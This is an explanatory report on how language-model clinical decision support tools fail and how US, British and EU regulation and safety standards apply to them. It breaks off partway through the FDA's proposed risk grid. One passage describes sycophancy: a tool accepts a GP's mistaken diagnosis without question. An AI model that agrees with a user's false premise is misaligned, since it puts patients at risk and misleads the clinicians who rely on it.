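# Safety and assurance requirements for language models in clinical decision support

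## What these tools do, how they fail, and who sets requirements for them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's illness. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Since about 2023, companies have also built it on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A doctor can describe a patient to one of these products in ordinary prose and, seconds later, get a list of possible diagnoses, a suggested treatment and links to guidelines.

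For safety purposes, the tool is the whole product that the clinician uses: the language model, its prompts, retrieved sources, filters and user interface. The supplier, which regulators call the "manufacturer", is the company that makes the tool and is legally responsible for it. Many suppliers don't train their own language model but build on a foundation model, a general-purpose language model that often belongs to another company. The deploying organisation is the hospital, clinic or health system that puts the tool into use. The supplier states the tool's intended use, meaning the purpose, users, patients and setting for which it offers the tool, and much of the tool's legal status depends on that statement.

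### Use by clinicians in 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question reported using AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The AMA's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers.) The 72% is a poor guide to the use of AI for decision support because the survey's list of 17 uses included billing codes and translation. Fewer doctors reported the two uses closer to decision support. 39% used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. All these figures are self-reported.

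OpenEvidence is a platform that answers clinicians' questions from retrieved medical literature, with citations. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed its use in the United States from server logs, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that by June the average active user sent 39.5 queries a month. At that rate, users sent about 28 million queries that month. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors, so an independent count would be welcome.

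About 70% of the surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. Doctors seem to turn to the platform for topics they know least about, where they are presumably also least likely to notice a wrong answer. They often do this on their own initiative. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) describes doctors bypassing the usual IT gatekeepers to use AI in care. Requirements on deploying organisations do not cover this use, because no organisation has deployed the tool.

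Figures from other countries are weaker evidence. In a poll of 650 Russian doctors, 63% said they had used AI on a question of diagnosis, treatment or prescribing in the previous three months, according to *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе*, a report on the trade site Sostav. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that around 40% of general practitioners (GPs) in the UK use AI scribes, but these tools write up consultations and do not advise on the patient.

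### From the patient record to the screen

A hypothetical tool for GPs reads the note of a consultation and suggests a diagnosis and a treatment. GPs use it in 1,000 consultations a week, and its answer is wrong in 5% of them. An answer counts as wrong if a careful colleague with the full record would reject the diagnosis or the treatment, or would find something essential missing. With these invented figures, the tool gives 50 wrong answers a week, or about 2,600 a year. Not all of these would harm a patient, because some errors are trivial and the GP will catch others.

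Between the record and the screen, the tool goes through five steps:

1. Input. The GP writes that a 58-year-old man has been tired for three months and has low haemoglobin and low iron stores. The software copies the note, perhaps with the medication list, allergies and recent blood results. Whatever the supplier leaves out at this point never reaches the model.
2. Retrieval. A search component looks for passages in guidelines and drug references that match the note, and adds the best matches to the text.
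3. Generation. The software joins the supplier's standing instructions (the prompt), the note and the retrieved passages, and sends them to the foundation model. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.
4. Filters. Further checks run on the draft. They may compare doses with a drug database, block topics outside the intended use, or strip out a citation that matches no retrieved document.
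5. Display. The screen shows the result, and the supplier decides how much of it appears at first glance, in what order, and with what links and warnings.

Some systems take in much more than a clinical note. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) list images, audio, laboratory results and waveforms as possible inputs. They note that risk also depends on what a system may do without a person acting, and the range they describe runs from drafting text for a clinician's approval to placing orders or sending messages to patients.

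A tester can describe in advance every kind of output that older software could give, which nobody can do for the invented tool. A rule-based alert follows a condition that somebody wrote out, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin. A fixed-output classifier takes a set list of measurements, or an image, and returns a label or a score, such as a risk of sepsis between 0 and 1.

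The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, set out the differences in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these products can accept open-ended input, produce variable output, perform many subtasks, and change over time as somebody alters the model, prompts, retrieval or filters. Because the input is open-ended, a GP can ask about a child even if the supplier meant the tool for adults. The range of tasks also makes the intended use less clear. The FDA gives the example of a conversation that starts with general information about anaemia and ends, several turns later, with an instruction to start a particular drug.

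Dependence on another company's model is perhaps the strangest feature of these tools as medical products. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a third-party foundation model may influence when the product refuses to answer, what content it allows, how it formats output and how versions are controlled. The model's owner can update it after the tool is on sale. Patil and colleagues add that vendors of commercial models sometimes do not disclose even the exact version. The tool's supplier may therefore be unable to inspect the model or prevent it from changing. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's position is that the supplier must still evaluate the finished device.

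### How the answers go wrong

Five kinds of failure come up again and again, and they overlap. The patients here are invented.

These tools can invent facts. For example, a woman has a chest infection, and her record has no entry on allergies. The tool writes "no known drug allergies" and suggests amoxicillin. The model computes likely continuations of text, and that phrase is common in medical notes. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that predicting the next word does not guarantee factual consistency or valid logic.

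Retrieval reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, which covers 11 early studies, reports that the platform avoided fabricated citations but still misinterpreted sources that it cited accurately. These errors may be harder to catch than a made-up reference, because a doctor who clicks on the link finds a real paper.

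An omission is an error in which the tool leaves out something the patient needed, such as a test or a warning. For the tired man of 58, the tool correctly names iron-deficiency anaemia and suggests iron tablets. Everything it says is true, but it does not mention investigating his bowel, where a slowly bleeding tumour could be the cause. Sha and colleagues single out omission and false reassurance as errors with lopsided consequences for patient safety. In this case, the man could die if the test is missed, whereas an unnecessary test would take up a morning.

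A tool can also give a confident wrong answer because its input is incomplete. For example, a 72-year-old woman sees her GP with a new headache. The GP doesn't ask about jaw pain or eyesight, so the note mentions neither, and the tool answers "tension headache" without asking for more information. She has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can blind a patient within days. Patil and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which leading models performed better on final diagnosis and management than on the early stage, when a doctor lists possible diagnoses under uncertainty. GP consultations mostly involve this early stage.

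These tools can also give different answers to the same case. A tool might suggest antibiotics for a sore throat on Monday, then suggest waiting when given an identical note on Tuesday. The model picks each fragment of text from a set of probabilities, so two runs can diverge early and end in different advice. According to an article in the National Law Review on the FDA's paper, people can also get different responses by phrasing the same question differently. Testing each case once works well for older software, but it isn't enough for these tools. If a tool gets a given case right nine times in ten (another invented figure), a tester who runs the case once will most likely see a correct answer and pass the tool.

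The last kind of failure is agreement with a clinician's mistaken premise, which AI researchers call sycophancy. For example, a GP types that a young man has gastroenteritis and asks which drug to give for the vomiting, but the GP's note records pain that has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, which suggests appendicitis. The tool names a drug without questioning the diagnosis. There is little direct evidence on this kind of failure. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) refers to an earlier benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for the public, was susceptible to "social anchoring", roughly a pull towards opinions that other people have already voiced. The review of OpenEvidence gives a hint of the problem in clinicians' tools, because the platform often reinforced decisions and did not alter them. The clinicians may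 have been mostly right, or the platform may have agreed with them even when they were wrong. The eleven studies are too limited in scope or confined to niche fields to show which explanation is correct.

The same failure can have different causes. The bowel investigation might be missing because the search component fetched an outdated guideline, because the model left it out, because a filter removed it, or because it sits below the visible part of the screen. The foundation model's developer could fix only the second of these. Whether a failure becomes a hazard, a way the tool could contribute to patient harm, depends on what happens next in the consultation, including whether the clinician shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

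### Who makes demands, and with what force

Only legislators and the regulators they empower can bind a supplier by law. In the United States, Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA enforces device law on the rest. The FDA also publishes guidance on how it interprets the statute, but this guidance has no legal force of its own. The agency updated its guidance on decision support in January 2026.

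The August discussion paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has even less force. The agency states on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and does not convey even proposed expectations about evidence. It set a comment deadline of 19 October 2026. Covington's lawyers think formal policy could be months or years away. They also note that the FDA published a discussion paper on earlier AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later, and that in the meantime its decisions on individual products showed suppliers what it would accept. A supplier would be unwise to ignore the 2026 paper just because it is not binding.

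In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act are binding law and apply directly in every member state. For high-risk systems, the AI Act places duties on the organisations that deploy them as well as on suppliers. The UK has its own binding device regulations, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. The MHRA has also published 44 recommendations from an independent commission, including continuous monitoring after approval and penalties for developers whose products fall short. These recommendations are not yet binding, and Eastern Eye's report attributes them to the regulator in one place and to the commission in another.

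The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise governments but not compel them. On 18 January 2024 it released guidance on large multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text. According to Baker McKenzie's *WHO Releases AI Ethics and Governance Guidance* (2024), the guidance leaves the primary responsibility for setting standards with governments. A WHO recommendation therefore binds a supplier only if a government writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract.

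Accreditation bodies inspect hospitals against their own standards. US federal law does not require hospitals to be accredited by the Joint Commission, the best-known of these bodies, but accreditation is a common route to payment from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Hospitals would therefore find it hard to refuse a requirement that such a body added to its standards. Professional associations have less influence. The World Medical Association (WMA) has a statement on AI in medical care, but it affects individual doctors mainly where a national association or licensing authority adopts it. Doctors' use of AI has grown quickly, though 88% of those in the AMA's survey rated it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time.

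Safety researchers cannot impose requirements, but they are often the most specific about what a supplier should show. Patil and colleagues sort uses by risk, with drafting letters and summarising visits in the lowest group, retrieving guidelines in the middle, and diagnosis and treatment recommendations in the highest. The invented GP tool belongs in the highest group, for which they want silent testing in live workflows before any clinician sees an output, then prospective studies, randomised trials where feasible, and monitoring after launch. The FDA's discussion paper invites comment on some of the same methods as options, including running a tool on live cases without letting its output affect care. For now, skipping every item on the researchers' list would not by itself break the law. The supplier's legal obligations depend first on whether the tool counts as a medical device.

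## Deciding whether the tool is a regulated medical device

In the United States, a company that makes a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and must give the agency evidence that it is safe and works. Software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device needs no such permission. Only some decision support software meets that definition, and a GP could not tell from the screen whether a particular product does.

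Under US law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added this section through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 version, then issued a corrected text on 29 January. Innolitics, a consultancy, transcribed the corrected text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

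### The four US criteria

Under Criterion 1, the supplier must not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. The FDA interprets this according to how raw the data are. A potassium level of 4.0 in the patient's record is acceptable, but the electrical response from which the laboratory machine calculated it is a signal. Software may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA concedes that there is a continuum between the two. Lawyers at Polsinelli complain in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) that the new text does little to show where on that continuum a pattern begins. The invented GP tool meets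 the criterion because it reads only text and finished results from the patient's record.

Under criterion 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information about the patient or general medical information, such as guidelines and published studies. The FDA expects the general information to be independently verified, reliable, free of material omissions and supported by evidence. The guideline passages that the tool retrieves fit this description easily. The foundation model is harder to fit, because it also draws on its training data, and nobody can list the texts behind a given answer. In one of its examples, the FDA treats software that drafts radiology reports as a device if it bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". On a strict reading, any tool whose model answers partly from its training data would also be a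 device. The FDA has not said whether it reads the rule so strictly. Its guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance leaves open how the agency will treat medical chatbots for clinicians.

Criterion 3 requires that the software support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or not, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which it thinks replaces or directs the professional's judgement. The invented tool gives one diagnosis and one treatment, so it does not meet this criterion.

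Criterion 4 is the hardest for a language model to meet. The supplier must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

### What changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer was a device even if no other answer made sense. The FDA still says that such software fails criterion 3, but it now says it does not intend to enforce device law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Lawyers call this "enforcement discretion". One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that usually lists several possible diagnoses but gives one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

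The FDA also deleted a statement that a risk score for a specific disease fails criterion 3, and now lists several kinds of risk score among its examples of enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it odd that the agency did not simply change its reading of the criterion. They write that the result for developers is the same today, but that the FDA can withdraw its discretion at any time. A supplier that relies on this discretion is selling a product that is still legally a device.

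Law firms disagreed about how the FDA had changed its treatment of software for urgent decisions. In 2022 the agency held that any software for time-critical decisions failed criterion 3. In January 2026 it moved its main objection to criterion 4, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Epstein Becker Green's lawyers, in the National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026), listed the removal from criterion 3 among the changes that ease the burden on developers. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) described the FDA as now considering urgency under both criteria. Polsinelli's lawyers noticed that some of the old wording remained under criterion 3 and suspected an oversight.

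They were probably right, since the correction of 29 January deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier update. But the examples at the end of the corrected text still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". This doesn't change a product's status, because software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being a device, and urgent software fails at least criterion 4. The FDA's new discretion for single answers doesn't cover urgent software either, because it applies only to software that meets the other criteria. Covington also concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed.

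More importantly, the FDA has not defined "time-critical". In its examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is a device that it will regulate, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant gets enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell how long the time frame must be to qualify for discretion. The invented tool also reads whatever note the GP writes, and sooner or later a note will describe an emergency such as a stroke. The supplier can exclude emergencies from the intended use, but the exclusion will be hard to defend if the tool still answers those notes.

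### What the clinician must be able to see

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician four sets of information:

1. Purpose. The intended use, including which professionals should use the software and for which patients.
2. Inputs. The medical information that the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
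3. Method and evidence. A plain-language description of how the supplier developed and validated the algorithm. It should cover the general approach (AI, for instance, or an expert panel), the data and the results of clinical studies. A clinician should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients, whether the supplier kept development and validation data separate, and for which groups performance is untested or highly variable.
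4. The individual patient. The relevant facts about this patient, together with what is unknown, such as a missing, corrupted or unexpected value.

These are recommendations, and a supplier may choose another approach if it lets the clinician independently review the basis for the software's output. The FDA also wants the clinician to be able to identify the sources, including the date or version of any guideline, and to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The most important details should come first to avoid overloading the reader.

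Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects software to give the clinician. Both involve software that ranks treatments for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer version, which identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and shows which studies most closely match the patient, is not a device. The depression version is a device because it gives the clinician neither the full reports nor the matching studies. In a third example, a supplier trained software for mammogram follow-up on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is still a device, partly because the clinician can't see which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

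For the 58-year-old man with iron-deficiency anaemia, the tool might meet criterion 4 by showing the haemoglobin and iron results it used, the guideline with its date, and the passage that applies to him. It might also state that the note doesn't mention bowel symptoms or family history, which may well prompt a GP to think of the missing bowel investigation.

The description of method and evidence is harder to provide. The supplier can report its own tests, but it may know little about the data another company used to train the foundation model. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the FDA's August discussion paper includes the idea that foundation model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency in confidence. This might help the FDA's reviewers, but GPs would not see the information.

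### One feature at a time

Small changes to the invented tool are enough to change its status. The table assumes that every version gives the clinician the information above.

| Version of the invented tool | Likely US status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives one diagnosis and one treatment | Device | Gives a specific output even when several options are reasonable |
| Gives a ranked list of options | Not a device, if the FDA accepts the model's sources and reasons | Meets all four criteria |
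| Gives a list, or one answer when the alternatives are highly improbable | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the law | Falls under the 2026 discretion |
| Gives a list, but also reads a photograph of a rash | Device | Analyses a medical image |
| Gives a list, but also predicts a heart attack within 24 hours | Device | Supports a time-critical decision |
| Gives the same list to the patient | Device | The user is not a health care professional |

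The tool becomes a medical device if it analyses a photograph of a rash, even one the patient took on a phone for some other reason, because the FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. A GP's description of the same rash in words doesn't change the tool's status. A single product can contain both device and non-device functions, so the supplier might keep the note-reading function outside regulation by separating it from the photograph analysis, but this won't work if the photograph feeds into the same recommendation.

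Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device, though software that makes the same recommendations to a GP may not be. However, the FDA has older policies of not enforcing device law on some low-risk software for patients.

The version with discretion, though it looks attractive to a supplier, depends on the model correctly identifying when the alternatives are improbable. When the tool answered only "tension headache" for the 72-year-old woman, giant cell arteritis was a reasonable alternative, so a single answer was not appropriate. The tool therefore fell outside the discretion in a case where its answer was dangerously wrong. Covington notes that the FDA does not define how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

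### Whether a clinician can review a language model's reasons

When a rule-based alert warns about ibuprofen and warfarin, the reason on the screen is the rule that triggered it. A language model's stated reasons are more text, generated in the same way as its answer. The tool might cite a particular guideline as its reason for recommending iron tablets, even though it would have given the same answer without that guideline. The explanation can be medically correct and still not describe what produced the recommendation. If reviewing the basis for a recommendation means seeing what produced it, a clinician cannot do that by reading the model's explanation. In its mammogram example, the FDA objects to undisclosed variables, which suggests that it intends this meaning.

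A doctor can judge a colleague's advice without inspecting the colleague's brain. She checks whether the facts about the patient are right and whether the guideline supports the advice, and then makes up her own mind. She can do the same with a language model if its links lead to real documents. On this reading, the supplier has to show that each source supports the statement next to it, and a tester can check this.

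This seems the more sensible reading of the statute, but it leaves two gaps. First, a tool can misread a source that it cites accurately, as OpenEvidence sometimes did, so the clinician has to read the cited passage. Second, citations do little to reveal omissions. In the anaemia case, a GP could confirm that the sources support every sentence and still miss the bowel investigation.

Checking also takes time. If it takes two minutes per consultation (an invented figure), the GPs who use the invented tool in 1,000 consultations a week would spend about 33 hours of that week checking. Some would skip the check and rely primarily on the tool. Criterion 4 does not directly prevent this, because it concerns what the supplier intends, not what GPs do. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

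### The case for and against a wider exemption

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had claimed more power than Congress gave it. The CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy said in April 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act. The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025, but a year later it relaxed some of the positions it had defended.

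Critics also raised practical objections. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who worried that developers would limit their products' capabilities to avoid the cost and uncertainty of device regulation. Covington adds that the old rule seemed to oblige developers to show a list of options even when only one was appropriate. Cooley criticises the evidence behind the FDA's concern about automation bias, for which the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The citation is weak, but that doesn't show that the bias is rare among doctors.

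Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about software that gives clinicians risk scores or likely diagnoses without having been properly validated. The agency also made the changes without asking for public comment.

Dropping the compulsory list was sensible, since adding four poor options to a good one doesn't protect anyone. The larger problem is that none of the four criteria sets a maximum error rate. A version of the invented tool that was wrong 200 times a week instead of 50 could also meet them, if the supplier described its validation results honestly. The FDA would not review either version before GPs started using it. The exemption therefore relies on clinicians to catch the errors, and it is much easier to defend for a tool with a narrow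 task and a few well-known sources than for one that will respond to any note.

### Great Britain and the European Union

British law has no equivalent of the four criteria. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. On 29 July 2026 the regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which explains how this definition applies to AI scribes. The guidance covers England, Scotland and Wales. The MHRA (2026) said in its announcement that the guidance does not change the law.

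A product that only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a letter, or suggests codes for conditions that somebody named aloud is not a medical device. It becomes one if it also suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it orders tests without a clinician's review. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe is a device because its "generated insights" button can produce diagnoses, even though the supplier says the product gives no clinical suggestions.

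The supplier's advertising can also determine whether a tool is a medical device. The MHRA describes two scribes that do the same thing, but only one is a device, because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that the regulator may treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them, not how they function. The BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision on scribes dismayed doctors and patient advocates, because it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. Their concern is justified even for scribes that only summarise, because if a summary leaves out chest pain, the next doctor may make a bad decision.

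The invented tool is clearly a medical device in Great Britain, because its purpose is to suggest diagnoses and treatments. It would very probably be in Class IIa, so an independent body would have to certify it before sale. Class IIa covers software that allows "direct diagnosis", which the MHRA interprets broadly to include software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis and software that the supplier says supports clinicians in diagnostic tasks. Providing a ranked list with full reasons might keep the tool outside device law in the United States, but would be unlikely to do so in Great Britain.

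The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland, has stricter classification rules. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa at least. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule puts a tool that might miss bowel cancer in Class III. EU guidance also considers how much weight the software's information carries in the decision, so a supplier would more likely argue for Class IIa or IIb. It is less clear how the EU will treat AI scribes, and Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology (AI scribes)* suggests that the MHRA may have confined its guidance to Great Britain because of this uncertainty.

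Under the AI Act, a device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. Device law requires this for Class IIa and above, so the invented tool would be high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two postponed dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices.

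The duties may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would revise Rule 11 and put some software in a lower risk class. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of the high-risk duties no longer apply to them directly. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree to the reform before it becomes law, and until then suppliers have to plan for the existing rules.

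### General-purpose chatbots

Whether a general-purpose chatbot is a medical device depends on the purpose its supplier claims for it, so it does not become one when a GP pastes in a clinical note and gets a diagnosis and a treatment. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. In Great Britain, the MHRA considers that misuse by users does not in itself give a product a new intended purpose.

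The MHRA looks at websites, sales presentations and advertisements as well as the label, and it expects manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design. If a company advertised a version of its chatbot to doctors as an aid to diagnosis, that version would be a medical device in Great Britain, regardless of any disclaimer in the small print. In the United States, the company would have to assess it against the four criteria.

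This gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible for their tools. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". One foundation model could give the same advice about the same patient through a regulated tool and an unregulated chatbot, but only the regulated tool's supplier would have to pay to show that it is safe. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

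### What the FDA has authorised so far

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that include AI. After the agency published its discussion paper in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none was a generative AI device.

One company's announcement seems to contradict this. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) said that the FDA had cleared its software, which the company described as the first medical device with patient-facing language models. In the company's example, the software adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin within limits that a doctor has approved. The FDA's definition may explain the discrepancy. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA counts a device as generative only if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. If fixed rules calculate UpDoc's insulin dose and the language model only handles the conversation, the FDA might not count the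 product as generative. Neither UpDoc nor the FDA has confirmed this explanation.

A device can use a foundation model without being generative. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared software in September that uses a foundation model to find and mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. These marks are a much narrower output than free text.

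Several generative products have a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA, which gives a company closer contact with the agency during development and review but does not permit it to sell the product. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists Cognita's chest X-ray product, designated in March 2026, and Aidoc's First Read, designated in June. Both draft X-ray findings for a radiologist to review. MedTech Dive also lists a product from Modella AI that analyses pathology images and clinical data. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced a designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The FDA has also admitted generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural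 therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

All four products with the breakthrough designation analyse images, so their developers could not have used the exemption for decision support. Suppliers of text-only tools can try to stay outside regulation, and Levy Friedman says that many are waiting for clearer rules because nobody wants to be "the guinea pig". Those rules have not yet been issued. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper. The supplier of the invented GP tool has no authorised product of the same kind from which to learn what evidence the FDA would accept.

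## Analysing the hazards and building the safety case

The supplier of the invented GP tool needs to know how the tool could hurt a patient, whether or not a regulator ever reviews it. Medicine has borrowed a procedure for this from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The supplier lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely the harm from each one is, adds controls, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting.

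### The standards

Device manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 14971, whose third edition dates from 2019. It is voluntary, but EU law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the European version meets the matching requirements of device law, and the FDA also recognises the standard. It describes how to manage risk but does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so each manufacturer has to set and defend its own criteria.

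England has two more standards, which cover health IT whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the supplier and DCB0160 to the deploying organisation. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and NHS buyers also require DCB0129 in their contracts. Version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160 date from 2018, before GPs used large language models. NHS England is reviewing both standards, so a supplier should confirm which version is in force before starting.

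Under each standard, the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician with training in risk management), keep a hazard log, and write a safety case report. The work is split because the two organisations know different things. For example, the supplier knows what the tool does when the allergy field is empty, and the practice knows that its doctors often leave it empty and type the allergy into the note.

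### From intended use to remaining risk

The supplier starts by defining the intended use. The invented tool is for adults in non-urgent consultations, and a GP reads every suggestion before acting on it. ISO 14971 also covers misuse that the supplier can reasonably foresee, so the analysis has to include a GP who asks the tool about a child. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, clinicians using the AMA's non-binding framework for AI agents also start by identifying the AI's task, patients and setting. They then identify what happens if it fails.

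Next, a small group that includes a GP, a pharmacist and an engineer lists the hazards. One method is to follow the information in a consultation from the record to the screen and ask at each step what could be missing, wrong, out of date or about another patient. The group can come close to a complete list for a rule-based alert, but not for a language model with open-ended input. It also helps to work backwards from harms, such as a missed cancer, to the ways the tool could contribute to them.

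Some hazards don't involve the tool's advice on the current patient. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intensive care trainee who learns an inaccurate resuscitation procedure from a model and later uses it in an emergency.

The group then rates each hazard. NHS guidance offers an example matrix with five levels of severity and five of likelihood, which combine into a score from 1 to 5. A hazard that could kill one patient scores 3 if its likelihood is "low" and 2 if it is "very low". A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, while a score of 2 is acceptable if the cost of further reduction would outweigh the benefit. The guidance defines these likelihoods in words rather than numbers, so two careful people could easily disagree about which one applies.

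ISO 14971 ranks design changes first among risk controls, then protective measures, then warnings and training. For allergies, the supplier could design the tool to name no drug until the GP has confirmed the patient's allergies. The supplier could also add a separate check on the tool's output. The weakest option is an on-screen reminder for GPs to check for allergies.

Controls can create new hazards, and the supplier has to analyse those too. If an allergy check gives too many false alarms, for instance, GPs will learn to dismiss it. Finally, the supplier judges the remaining risks, individually and together, against the criteria it set at the start.

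Acceptance criteria are hard to write for a product whose output varies. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that they should come from the product's design requirements, and that the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI does not discuss how to write them. She thinks the question of how to write design requirements should arguably come before any discussion of risk.

### The FDA's risk grid

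The FDA's non-binding discussion paper of August 2026 contains 26 questions, and comments closed on 19 October. The FDA left open whether existing law allows the approaches it describes. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that they would almost certainly require Congress to change the law, but Lenz thinks only the ideas for monitoring products after launch may need new powers. According to Mondaq, the head of the FDA's digital health centre told the news site STAT that the agency's goal is "formal policy guidance".

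The paper proposes to rate each function of a product on two axes. One is the function's activity, which has four levels:

1. It gives non-directive information, such as a score for cardiovascular risk.
2. It directs someone towards an action, such as seeking emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
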